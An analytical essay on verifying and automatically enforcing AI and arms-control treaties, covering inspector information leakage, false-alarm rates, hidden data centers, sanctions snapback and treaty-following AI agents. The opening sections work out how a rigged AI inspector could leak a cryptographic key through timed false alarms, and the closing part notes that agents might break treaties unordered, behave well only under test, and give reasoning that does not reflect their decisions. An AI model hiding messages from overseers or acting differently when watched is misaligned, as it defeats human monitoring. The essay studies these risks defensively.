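Wiping the inspector's memory cannot remove information that its verdicts have already revealed. If inspectors at 1,000 sites report once a week whether each site complied, each yes or no carries at most one bit, so the verdicts can reveal at most 1,000 × 52 = 52,000 bits a year. That is 6.5 kilobytes, or roughly a thousand words of plain text. If each inspector can choose among four answers, as Rowstron's auditor does, the limit doubles.

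This is far too little to steal a large AI model. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, is 16 trillion bits, which would take about 300 million years to send through the weekly verdicts. But a cryptographic key that protects the model may be only 256 bits long. One rigged inspector could send it in just under five years, and 256 inspectors who all had the key could send it in a week.

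When a state complies, an inspector can hide a message only by raising false alarms. One false alarm could fall in any of 52,000 combinations of site and week, so its position alone carries almost 16 bits. Rigged inspectors that coordinated across all the sites could send a 256-bit key with 21 false alarms in a year. That is an error rate of 0.04 percent, which the state might well blame on ordinary mistakes. Keeping reports short is therefore not enough to protect a key.

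The sealed rooms should have no connection to one another, and the Prover should keep keys out of the data the inspector reads. Cankaya's computers also have to agree before a verdict leaves the room, so a rigged model cannot raise a false alarm alone. It can still leak one bit to the Verifier each time it disagrees on purpose. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on how many such disagreements they will tolerate before they investigate.

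The calculation also leaves out the hashes, which add up to far more than 52,000 bits a year. The agreed formula protects the Prover here because it determines every hash, so a device cannot alter one without the Prover noticing. The number of hashes still reveals roughly how busy the data center is.

### What still leaks

A treaty on data centers has to list their locations, and an enemy could use the list to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman give this risk as a reason why the nuclear deal with Iran covered reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Satellites can already find the largest data centers, so listing those reveals little, but listing smaller sites would reveal more, especially any on military bases. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would report their location by measuring how quickly they exchange messages with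 servers around the world. These reports might reveal only the general area, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

The Verifier gives away information through its tests. A test of whether a model can help design a weapon may itself contain knowledge about weapons, and the choice of questions may show what the Verifier suspects. Harack and colleagues recommend opening the equipment to both sides but keeping the content of the tests secret. Keeping it secret would be difficult in Cankaya's sealed room, because the Prover's computer receives everything the Verifier sends in.

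Computers also leak information through side channels, physical effects such as radio waves or small changes in the current on a power line. Cankaya thinks it realistic to hold hidden signals from a data center below a few kilobits per second, which would be too slow for many kinds of cheating. That is still far too fast for the sealed room, where Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. At one kilobit per second, a hidden signal would carry as much in 52 seconds as all the weekly verdicts do in a year. But the room might hold only three racks of equipment, so guards could protect it much more closely than a whole data center.

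The hardest leak to prevent comes after an alarm, when a state that did nothing wrong may have to open its files to prove its innocence. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how much the accused must disclose at each stage of an investigation. This would help, but a government that wanted to see a rival's files would still have a reason to cause alarms. Automatic enforcement increases the pressure to disclose, because the accused may have to reveal its secrets quickly or accept the penalty.

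Better AI may also make each leak more useful to an enemy. Vaynman (2021) points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, because states have to weigh the benefits of the extra information against the harm it could do them.

### Missiles, laboratories and troops

These methods suit data centers because software can record a hash of a computation when it runs and repeat the computation later. Most military activity leaves no such record.

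Missile launchers are a partial exception, since states can count many of them without going inside. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, satellites can observe missile silos, bombers at air bases and submarines in port. A government could show whether its silos hold missiles by opening the doors when a satellite passes. AI could help sort the images. Warheads are much smaller, and checking them would require something like the neutron method.

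Laboratories are harder to check because forbidden work can look like permitted work. Coe and Vaynman write that making nuclear material requires large plants, but a state could build the material into a weapon quickly at many military bases and disguise the work as tests of conventional explosives. An AI inspector could read a laboratory's records without revealing them, but scientists can leave experiments out of those records.

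The facts that a treaty on troops would limit are often the same facts that states want to keep secret. If France had seen a count of Britain's soldiers and their supplies in the 1930s, it would have learned exactly what Britain wanted to hide. An inspector that reported only whether the army was below a limit would reveal less, but it would first need cameras or people on the bases to do the counting.

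Data centers are harder to check without exposing secrets when armies and intelligence agencies use them. A random sample of the work done in a shared data center might include an agency's work, and exempting that work would give the state a place to cheat. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI computing away from sensitive sites where possible.

### What exists in 2026

Most of the parts for checking a data center exist in some form, but nobody has combined them into a working system. The table draws mainly on Cankaya's survey.

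| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial devices that record traffic for stock exchanges and police | A device that hashes AI traffic and that rival states have tested |
| Removal of hidden signals from network traffic | A research device built on a programmable switch | A version with its functions fixed in hardware |
| Exact repetition of AI computations | A demonstration on a model with 4 billion parameters | Fast repetition of the largest models |
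| Sealed room | Simpler machines for checking warheads | A room with computers from rival suppliers |
| AI inspector | Prototypes that read files or measurements | Reliable resistance to deception and backdoors |
| Memory wiping | Early experiments | A test that accounts for all hidden storage |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Slow proofs for medium-sized models | Proofs that are fast enough for routine use |

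Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that, until researchers made substantial progress, states could get around monitoring built into chips or attached to them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that physical inspections can often compensate for this weakness in the meantime. An early treaty could rely on such inspections, but that would give foreign inspectors more of the access that governments fear.

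## How accurate monitoring must be before a response can be automatic

A government that receives a doubtful report from human inspectors can ask more questions before it acts. Automatic enforcement removes that pause, so the report must be reliable enough to act on as it stands. Its reliability depends on three numbers. The detection rate is the share of violations that the monitor catches, the false-alarm rate is the share of lawful activity that it wrongly flags, and coverage is the share of relevant sites that it sees. A monitor can catch every violation at the sites it sees and still often flag lawful activity there and miss violations everywhere else.

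### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an AI inspector checks 1,000 sites every day and raises one false alarm per 100,000 checks. One site breaks the treaty every ten years, and the inspector catches 99 percent of violations. In an average year:

- checks: 1,000 × 365 = 365,000
- false alarms: 365,000 ÷ 100,000 = 3.65
- real alarms: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099
- share of alarms that are real: 0.099 ÷ (0.099 + 3.65) ≈ 2.6 percent

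This inspector is very accurate, but it raises about 37 false alarms for each real one because nearly all its checks are of sites that are doing nothing wrong. If governments wanted ten real alarms for each false one, they could tolerate only about one false alarm a century. At 365,000 checks a year, that is about 2.7 false alarms per 100 million checks, roughly 1/370 of the rate in the example.

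| Change to the example | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.65 | 2.6% |
| The inspector catches every violation | 3.65 | 2.7% |
| One violation a century instead of one a decade | 3.65 | 0.3% |
| Monthly checks instead of daily ones | 0.12 | 45% |
| 2.7 errors in 100 million checks | 0.0099 | 91% |

Catching the last 1 percent of violations barely makes alarms more trustworthy. If the treaty deters cheating well, violations become rarer, so each alarm is less likely to indicate a real one, even though the monitoring is just as accurate. Checking monthly helps much more, but only if violations last long enough for a monthly check to catch them. A state could finish a short training run between checks.

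Confirming such a low error rate by running the system would take about 300 years at 365,000 checks a year. To show with 95 percent confidence that the inspector errs less than 2.7 times in 100 million, testers would need about 110 million checks of lawful activity with no false alarms. They could replay recorded or simulated data much faster, but they would have to assume that the test data resemble real sites.

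Engineers usually design detectors for people who will investigate each alarm. *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Jones, Bandstra and Faaland, 2025) gives one false alarm every eight hours as an example of an acceptable limit for equipment that searches for lost or stolen radioactive material. At that rate, a single detector running continuously would produce 1,095 false alarms a year.

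A design for enforcing the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has a similar problem. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) describes a fleet of inspection satellites that would fire beams at the satellites in a large constellation and measure what comes back. The fleet would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a single warhead. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would also flag up to about ten satellites without warheads, so even if one satellite did carry a warhead, as few as one alarm in twelve would be real. The alarms would help identify suspicious satellites, but no government should want them to trigger a penalty automatically.

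Developers may also build a detector before they know how rare its target is. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) concerns software that searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel below the ocean's surface. Its developers trained it on equal numbers of images with and without waves, before they knew what share of incoming images would contain any. They later prioritized avoiding false alarms and accepted a detection rate as low as 80 percent, partly because a newer version could recheck old images and find waves that an earlier one had missed. Treaty monitors could make the same choice only for violations that governments can still undo when they find them late.

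### A second look

A second sensor could check each alarm from the inspector in the example, so the inspector would not have to become 370 times better by itself. If the second sensor wrongly confirmed no more than about 1 in 370 false alarms, governments would get the ten real alarms they want for each false one.

The Federation of American Scientists describes a pair of this kind for counting bombers. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would image air bases, and an algorithm would identify the bombers. When the weather allowed, optical satellites would read codes painted on the aircraft. Because the two sensors work differently, the same accident is unlikely to cause false readings in both. In 1983, for example, sunlit clouds set off a false alarm of American missiles in the Soviet satellite system, but they would not have set off the same alarm in ground radar.

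A second inspection could also reduce false alarms in orbit. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (2025) simulates a small satellite that follows a suspect satellite from 4 kilometers away and measures the neutrons that protons in space knock out of a nuclear weapon. In about a week, it would detect a weapon with more than 99 percent probability and a false-alarm rate below 1.1 percent. If one warhead were in orbit, the small satellite could examine every satellite that the first fleet flagged, and the two methods' errors were independent, there would be about eight real alarms for each false one. But the errors might not be independent, because both methods detect radiation from the weapon. Harmless radioactive equipment might set off both, and shielding, whose effects the study leaves to later work, might hide a weapon from both.

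Even a few shared errors make a second sensor much less useful. Suppose that 1 percent of the false alarms in the original example come from something that causes both sensors to err, such as an unusual but permitted repair. About 0.037 false alarms a year would then pass the second check, and only 73 percent of alarms would be real. A third sensor with the same weakness would not help. Two AI models trained on similar images may well share more than 1 percent of their mistakes. Repeated checks of one site are not independent either, since a plant with an odd cooling system might trigger a false alarm every day until someone corrected the software.

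Error rates also measure accidental failures, but an opponent will look for ways to make the monitor fail. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a state could put inflatables or coverings in a missile silo to make it look loaded or empty. Because satellite orbits are predictable, the state could also load missiles when no satellite was overhead. Loading a Russian SS-18 missile took about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass more often than every 12 hours to observe it.

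The designers of a treaty that uses two sensors therefore have to choose which kind of deception to risk. If the response requires both sensors to detect a violation, a cheater can escape by hiding the violation from just one. If either sensor can trigger the response, a hostile government can get an innocent rival punished by causing a single false reading. Diplomats who saw suspicious evidence could ask who would gain from forging it, but a fixed trigger can only account for forgeries its designers anticipated.

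### Proving that no hidden site exists

All these figures assume that the inspector knows where to look. An inspector that covers 85 percent of the relevant sites and catches 99 percent of the violations there would catch about 84 percent of all violations if cheaters picked sites at random. But a cheater would use the sites that aren't covered, where the inspector catches nothing.

Before the Gulf War, nuclear inspectors checked only the facilities that governments had declared. According to *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), the exposure of Iraq's secret nuclear program after 1991 led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gave inspectors more access to undeclared sites.

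Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that an AI treaty would break down first over hidden sites. The research group Epoch AI studies large data centers mostly through satellite images, permits and company statements, according to its *Methodology*. Koopmanschap and Barten say the group had located the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It was looking only for the biggest sites, so a government could find more. But the group warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites are too obscure to find, and that those using less than 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power.

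Small sites are hard to find because they look ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a satellite image classifier built by Joshua Clymer in 2025 found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing capacity. The cooling equipment explains much of the difference:

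| Size in H100s | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

One draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten review would require monitoring to start at 16 H100s. Clymer's test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody in the test was trying to hide. When a state does try to hide facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would go undetected.

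A broader test, *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), gave weaker results. It measures how well general-purpose models recognize infrastructure in satellite data. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of real targets that a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The best score was 0.51 for data centers and 0.20 for electrical substations. A monitor that missed half the data centers, and was wrong about half of those it reported, would score 0.5. The researchers trained only a simple final layer on top of each model, so fuller training might do better, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centers from other data centers. People also have to clean up the results for sites that nobody hides. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), which mapped the world's solar farms and onshore wind turbines, lists the labor of filtering out false positives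 among the main difficulties of such work.

#### A data center under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a seabed cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s. It would use 150 to 200 megawatts and might consist of 75 to 100 sealed pods about 35 meters deep. Even a slow current would carry away enough heat that the surface would warm by less than its normal variation. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a floating microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to detect them, which usually means entering the country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms make the same hum, so hearing it would not prove that anyone had broken a treaty.

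Construction would be much harder to hide. The site would need pressure hulls from one of perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards, and power cables laid by one of a similar number of suitable ships. Satellites can watch the shipyards and ships, and radar can find ships that have switched off their tracking signals. Repairs would also attract attention. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted about every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data center underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

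#### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

A treaty could avoid much of this search by tracking chips. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and three companies make the memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, a hidden site could use only chips made before the treaty began. They estimate that about a million existing chips would remain unaccounted for even after more tracing, which would limit the largest hidden cluster to roughly that size.

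This is the best available answer to the problem of hidden sites, because inspectors can check a few factories far more thoroughly than the whole world. But a million chips is about ten times as many as in Teague and colleagues' undersea example. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a state needs to build a dangerous model, so a hidden stock of old chips could matter more each year. Baker and colleagues would also use suppliers' records of other specialized parts, inspect suspicious buildings, and check building plans for hidden rooms.

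The problem is easier for missile treaties. Digging a silo for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic meters of earth, and in 2021 private analysts found hundreds of new Chinese silos in satellite images within two months. But the Federation of American Scientists thinks satellites could miss the movement of a few warheads, because their coverage is not continuous. It expects monitors to judge compliance from inconsistencies over a long period. For example, a base might report missile maintenance far more often than it should need any. Such evidence can justify suspicion, but it is a poor trigger for an automatic response because there may be no single event that proves a violation. If negotiators set a limit on maintenance visits in advance, a cheater would stay just below it.

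Daley accepts that monitors will never prove that nobody is cheating. They should try to catch significant cheating early enough for governments to respond. Negotiators then have to decide how large a hidden project they will tolerate, and an automatic response does nothing about projects below that size.

### Penalties when the evidence is noisy

Economists studied a similar problem in cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high by producing less. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, consider companies that can see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that someone cheated or only that customers bought less. If the price falls below an agreed trigger, all the companies return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, which costs them all money, and then cooperate again.

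Let γ be a company's profit per period while the cartel cooperates and δ its profit during a price war. Let β be the value today of a dollar earned one period later, F the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a period when everyone complies, and T − 1 the length of the price war. The company's expected profits are worth

V = δ / (1 − β) + (γ − δ) / (1 − β + (β − β^T)F)

The first part is what the company would earn without a cartel, and the second is its gain from the cartel. If monitoring is perfect, F is zero and the length of the price war doesn't affect the gain, because the threat is never carried out. If F is above zero, longer price wars reduce the gain, even though nobody cheats.

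Green and Porter illustrate this with weekly prices, a 2.5 percent chance of a false trigger each week, and price wars that last ten weeks. On average, the companies cooperate for 40 weeks before the next price war begins, so they spend a fifth of their time punishing one another even though none of them has cheated. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for an American railroad cartel of the 1880s.

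The companies in the model know that weak demand caused the low price, but they cannot agree to ignore it, because each could then produce more than its share and let the others blame demand. A treaty has the same problem with any false alarm that looks exactly like cheating. Unlike the cartel, which has to punish everyone, a treaty can limit its response to the site an AI inspector identifies.

That greatly affects how much harm false alarms do. Suppose two states each have half of the 1,000 sites in the earlier example, and both always comply. Each has about 1.8 false alarms a year. If an alarm shuts down the site for a day, each state loses about two site-days a year out of 182,500. If an alarm brings a year of sanctions against the whole country, and further alarms during that year have no effect, each state spends about 65 percent of its time under sanctions. Even if the inspector made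 only 2.7 errors in 100 million checks, each state would face a year of undeserved sanctions about once in 200 years. Governments might accept undeserved sanctions that rarely, but probably not an undeserved military strike.

A later result in economics supports the opposite conclusion. The economist David Pearce, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), says that mild punishments for a wide range of evidence generally work less well than harsh punishments for a narrow range, because the wider range is worse at separating good behavior from bad. On this view, a treaty should punish severely but only on the most damning evidence.

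This advice is good only if governments know how often innocent states produce damning evidence. With a new AI inspector they would be guessing, because the rarest errors take longest to measure. A forger would also try to produce the evidence that carries the harshest penalty. Until an inspector has a long record, it is safer to keep automatic penalties short and limited to the suspected site, and to require more evidence for harsher ones.

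Trade agreements provide another reason for moderate penalties. George Downs and David Rocke argued in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995) that governments cannot predict how strongly voters and industries will later press them to break a trade rule. If the penalty is too high, a government would have to keep the rule even when doing so was ruinous at home, so it may refuse to sign. The postwar trade agreement GATT therefore let a government temporarily protect a struggling industry, while its partners could withdraw concessions of equal value. Rosendorff and Milner, in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, also explain this flexibility as a rational response to uncertainty. The argument applies only partly to weapons and AI, where a single violation may do far more harm than a temporary tariff.

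Governments could also make the rule less demanding. Green and Porter cite a finding that a cartel does best if it gives up some profit in normal times, because its members then have less reason to cheat and need fewer and shorter price wars. Governments would likewise gain less by exceeding a looser cap on training runs, so a smaller penalty could deter cheating. But a looser cap would also allow more of the activity the treaty was meant to limit.

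Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspended access to the other side's markets. Closer inspection is the better automatic response to a first alarm, because it harms a compliant state relatively little and provides the further check that most alarms would need.

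## How automatic responses work and what commitment problem they solve

Even when further checks confirm a violation, governments often don't punish it, because punishment hurts their own countries too. Sanctions harm the exporters and banks of the country that imposes them, and a military strike may start a war. Each government would also prefer that another one do the punishing. By the time inspectors report, punishment usually cannot undo the violation, so a government that considers only future consequences has good reason to protest and do nothing more.

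A state considering cheating can predict this, and it will discount any threat to punish it. This is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot assure others that it will later do what it promises now. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions a well-known solution from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel makes the threat to keep going believable, because they can no longer swerve. Automatic enforcement would make a threat to punish believable in the same way.

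Governments can also build a reputation by punishing small violations, but Leskelä points out that good conduct when the stakes are low is weak evidence of good conduct when they are high. Someone who plans far ahead will keep small promises whether or not they would keep large ones, and a contest that could eliminate a rival leaves few future dealings in which a good reputation would help.

### The deterrence condition

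Let p be the chance that monitors detect a violation, q the chance that a response follows, L the loss that the response causes, and G the violator's gain. A state that weighs average outcomes complies when

p × q × L ≥ G

The table shows how large the loss must be for different chances of detection and response.

| Chance of detection | Chance of response | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain |
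|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

If governments respond to only one confirmed violation in five, a perfect inspector hardly helps, lowering the loss needed to deter a violation from 5.6 times the gain to 5 times. Making the response certain lowers it to 1.1 times. An inspector that misses half of all violations, but whose findings always have consequences, deters better than a perfect one that governments usually ignore. This is the strongest argument for automatic enforcement. Certain responses also mean that milder penalties can be enough, which matters when some alarms are false.

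In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that an AI pact does not need trust or perfect verification if cheating is detectable enough and brings large enough losses to make compliance rational. This is the same condition in words, and it fails when the gain from cheating is too large. A state that expects a lasting military lead from a secret bomb or AI system may consider that lead worth any loss others could impose, and once it has the weapon, it may be able to resist punishment. Denial avoids this problem because it makes the forbidden act impossible or useless, which reduces the gain G instead of raising the loss L.

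### Four kinds of response

A response that nobody has to approve still needs the authority and the means to work against a state that has changed its mind. Proposals for automatic enforcement differ mostly in where those means would come from.

| Response | Trigger | Who could block it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that refuse forbidden work | A missing license code, or the chip's own reading of the task | The issuer of the codes, or an owner who can alter the chip | Only in commercial products, not in a treaty |
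| Deposits that a violator forfeits | A report from an agreed arbitrator or sensor | The arbitrator, or whoever holds the money | Escrow accounts exist, mostly for other purposes |
| Sanctions that return unless a vote stops them | A complaint by a party to the deal | A Security Council majority with no veto against it; later, any country that ignores the sanctions | Yes, for Iran |
| Force used by machines | Sensor readings | The government that controls the weapons | Only as national retaliation, not in a treaty |

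The monthly license codes described earlier are a form of denial in which the chips stop by default, so delay no longer helps the cheater. A chip could also check the work itself, but it would have to recognize a forbidden computation from its pattern of operations. In 2021 the chipmaker Nvidia sold graphics cards that recognized one kind of cryptocurrency mining and roughly halved its speed. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that removed the limit.

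A state under a treaty would try much harder than cryptocurrency miners to remove such a limit, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand it. If engineers solved that problem, the chips would provide real enforcement power, because a government can't order a chip to run without its code. But it would cover only chips built this way, not older ones that a state might have hidden. The governments of the few countries where companies make advanced chips would also have to require the mechanism and agree on who holds the keys.

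Machines that use force are the most extreme case. Leskelä cites a control system that the Soviet Union presumably built during the Cold War to launch a nuclear counterattack based on sensor readings, with as little human involvement as possible. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to send the launch order. The Soviet government told almost no one about the system, which defeated much of its purpose, because a threat cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it.

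This kind of machine relies on power a government already has. A government with nuclear missiles arranged for them to be used if its leaders were dead. To enforce a treaty the same way, states would first have to give the system weapons. Leskelä also notes that simple automatic devices suit destructive threats much better than complicated bargains, which few such devices could represent. Destructive threats are therefore the easiest responses to automate, but they are also the ones where a false alarm would do the most harm.

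### Deposits and smart treaties

A deposit solves the punisher's problem by collecting the penalty in advance. Each state pays money to a third party and forfeits it if it violates the agreement. Nobody has to persuade a government to pay after it has cheated, and the victim gains from the penalty instead of losing from it.

In 2020 Reinsberg proposed that states automate treaty enforcement with smart contracts. A smart contract is a program that transfers money when agreed conditions occur. It is stored on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. Lehmann (2025) replies in *Smart treaties* that smart contracts would bind states far less than Reinsberg hoped. Lehmann compares a smart contract to a ticket machine, which can respond only to what people put into it. If a treaty fines the aggressor in a war, someone has to enter which state attacked, and the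 program can pay out only money that the states have already deposited.

Reinsberg suggested two automatic sources of information. One was a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay, for instance, one dollar if country B invaded country A. A price near one dollar would count as proof of the invasion. But an ordinary market needs a trusted judge to decide which contracts pay. Without a judge, the price depends only on what traders expect other traders to pay, and a government with billions at stake could buy enough contracts to push the price to where it wanted.

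Reinsberg's other suggestion was to connect sensors directly to the blockchain. Lehmann accepts that this is technically possible but doubts that states would trust such devices with so much money. Whoever ran them would become the arbitrator. A reliable AI inspector could supply the missing facts, which would answer part of this objection, but the states would still have to agree on who built it.

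Better inspection does not get states to put up the deposits that automatic forfeiture requires. Lehmann finds two roughly comparable deposits in the past. Iran deposited $3.95 billion under the Algiers Accords of 1981, which ended the hostage crisis with the United States, and Libya deposited $4.6 billion in 2003 to end sanctions over the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 (both sums in 2024 prices). Both deposits concerned past acts, so they are weak evidence that a state would stake money on its own future conduct. They are also small compared with the sums involved in AI. If the chance of detection is 0.9 and forfeiture is certain, a $4 billion deposit deters only violations worth less than $3.6 billion, and a leading AI data center can cost several times as much.

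Putting the deposit on a blockchain would place it outside the control of any one country's banks, which Lehmann considers the main advantage over an ordinary account. But the deposit would have to be in cryptocurrency, so if the currency lost half its value, the penalty would too. A thief who stole the arbitrator's secret key could send the money to either side, and if the arbitrator lost the key, nobody could report a violation.

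People can also interfere with a blockchain. In 2016 someone exploited a programming error to take $50 million from a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. The people who ran the network rewrote its transaction history to reverse the theft. They probably did the right thing, but a government facing a penalty of billions would notice that enough people had agreed to override a supposedly unstoppable program.

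A deposit supplies enforcement power up to the amount paid in, which may explain why states have used deposits so little. Lehmann asks why they did not make more use of ordinary escrow accounts, which have been available all along, and leaves the question open. A likely answer is that a government able to afford a deposit large enough to deter it would rather not hand over the money.

### The Iran snapback

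Sanctions that return by default have had a real test. Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear program, several of which imposed sanctions. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits and inspections in exchange for relief. The Western governments worried that if Iran later cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact*, explain how Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, got around the veto:

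1. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be a significant failure to keep the commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the Council did not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day.

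This reversed the effect of a veto. Normally any of the five permanent members can block sanctions, but here any one of them could restore sanctions by vetoing a resolution to keep them lifted. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, warned that other countries might one day use the same device to bypass an American veto. Sievers and Daws answer that each permanent member could have vetoed Resolution 2231 itself, and could veto any future arrangement like it. The five had agreed in advance to a special rule that applied to one country and was due to expire after ten years.

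The UN sanctions on Iran would return automatically, but only after a government decided to complain. France dates Iran's violations of the nuclear deal from 2019, the year after the United States abandoned it. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the return of sanctions. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members replied that a country that had left the deal could not use its provisions, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020), and the Council's president took no further action. The resolution specified the response in detail but did not settle who could trigger it after a country withdrew from the deal.

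Britain, France and Germany waited until 28 August 2025 to trigger the mechanism, seven weeks before it was due to expire. They had offered to extend it if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. So they used the threat for bargaining, as governments generally do. The automatic penalty came about six years after the violations began, and it had probably lost much of its force by then because the United States had already restored its own sanctions, which left Iran with less to lose.

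Russia objected that the three countries had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. The Council voted anyway on 19 September, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* describes. Four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favor, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

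Russia rejected the result, telling the Council after the second vote that "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. China took the same position. The UN Secretariat and most Council members consider the sanctions binding, but Russia and China have obstructed the sanctions through every other decision that needs their consent.

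As a result, the committee that supervises the sanctions held no meetings between September 2025 and June 2026, although it was supposed to resume work, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). The committee works by consensus, and opposition from Russia and China apparently stopped it from updating the list of sanctioned parties and appointing eight experts to investigate violations. It still received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, which suggests some governments took the freeze seriously. By August 2026 the dispute had kept the Council from choosing committee leaders for eight months, its longest such delay ever, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026).

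On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the experts' mandate, although eleven members supported it. No expert had started work. The Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) adds that France was considering a substitute like the monitoring team that several countries formed after Russia ended a similar UN panel on North Korea in 2024. A VOA editorial repeats Washington's accusation that Russia sent Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, a transfer that the restored sanctions would forbid.

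The snapback therefore took legal effect but worked only partly in practice. Its designers ensured that no state could veto the return of sanctions, but states could still veto decisions about who would monitor them. A better design would also have appointed the experts in advance and kept them in office unless the Council voted to dismiss them. An AI inspector that ran by default could avoid this problem because it would not need a yearly mandate.

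Even so, neither change would make Russia turn away Iranian cargo at its ports. The snapback supplied the authority for sanctions but relied on each government to enforce them. It affected Iran's dealings with countries that accepted the restored sanctions, but it could not force other countries to comply. The sanctions also did not restore inspections. UN inspectors have been unable to check Iran's stock of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

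### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Snapbacks and deposits are meant to make the threat of punishment believable. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, instead addresses a state's promise to comply. It proposes that governments use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that follow orders unless an order would break a designated treaty.

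Suppose a treaty bans cyberattacks on power grids, and an official tells an AI agent to disable a rival's electricity supply. Before acting, the agent would compare the goal and its planned steps with the treaty. If a step might break a rule, the agent would consider the possible readings of that rule and any rulings by a court or arbitrator that the treaty recognizes, and estimate the chance that the step is a violation. If that chance exceeded a limit, which the treaty might set, the agent would refuse and might suggest a lawful alternative. Otherwise it would go ahead.

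The article argues that ordinary AI agents will make treaties harder to keep. An official who receives an illegal order may refuse it, leak it or hesitate for fear of prosecution. An agent loyal only to its government has fewer reasons to hesitate, and it might even break a treaty without an order because it judges that this would help. Other countries could not tell whether someone had ordered the violation and would probably assume that someone had. The article cites experiments in which people who wanted a task done dishonestly got their way more often with machines than with human helpers. A government that meant to comply could therefore find it harder to convince other countries that it would.

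Treaty-following agents could also make promises to share profits more believable. A country that is behind in AI may agree to limits in return for part of the leader's future profits, but the leader will have less reason to pay as its advantage grows. The leader's own agents could handle the payments and refuse orders to stop them.

All this depends on whether rivals can confirm which agents a government is using. A ministry could publish its agents' instructions and then run different ones, or pass the forbidden task to another department, a private company or a person. The article accepts that these workarounds would undermine a treaty that covered only some agents. It also warns that current training methods don't reliably make models obey rules, since some behave well only when they recognize a test, and that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

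Leskelä suggests a possible remedy when discussing how AI systems might come to trust one another. Several parties could jointly build an arbitrator, an AI much more capable than the systems it examines, whose only job would be to report whether those systems intend to keep their commitments. Parties might accept this more readily than an overseer that punishes. But the arbitrator would have to stay more capable than every system it checked, which could take more resources than the agreements are worth.

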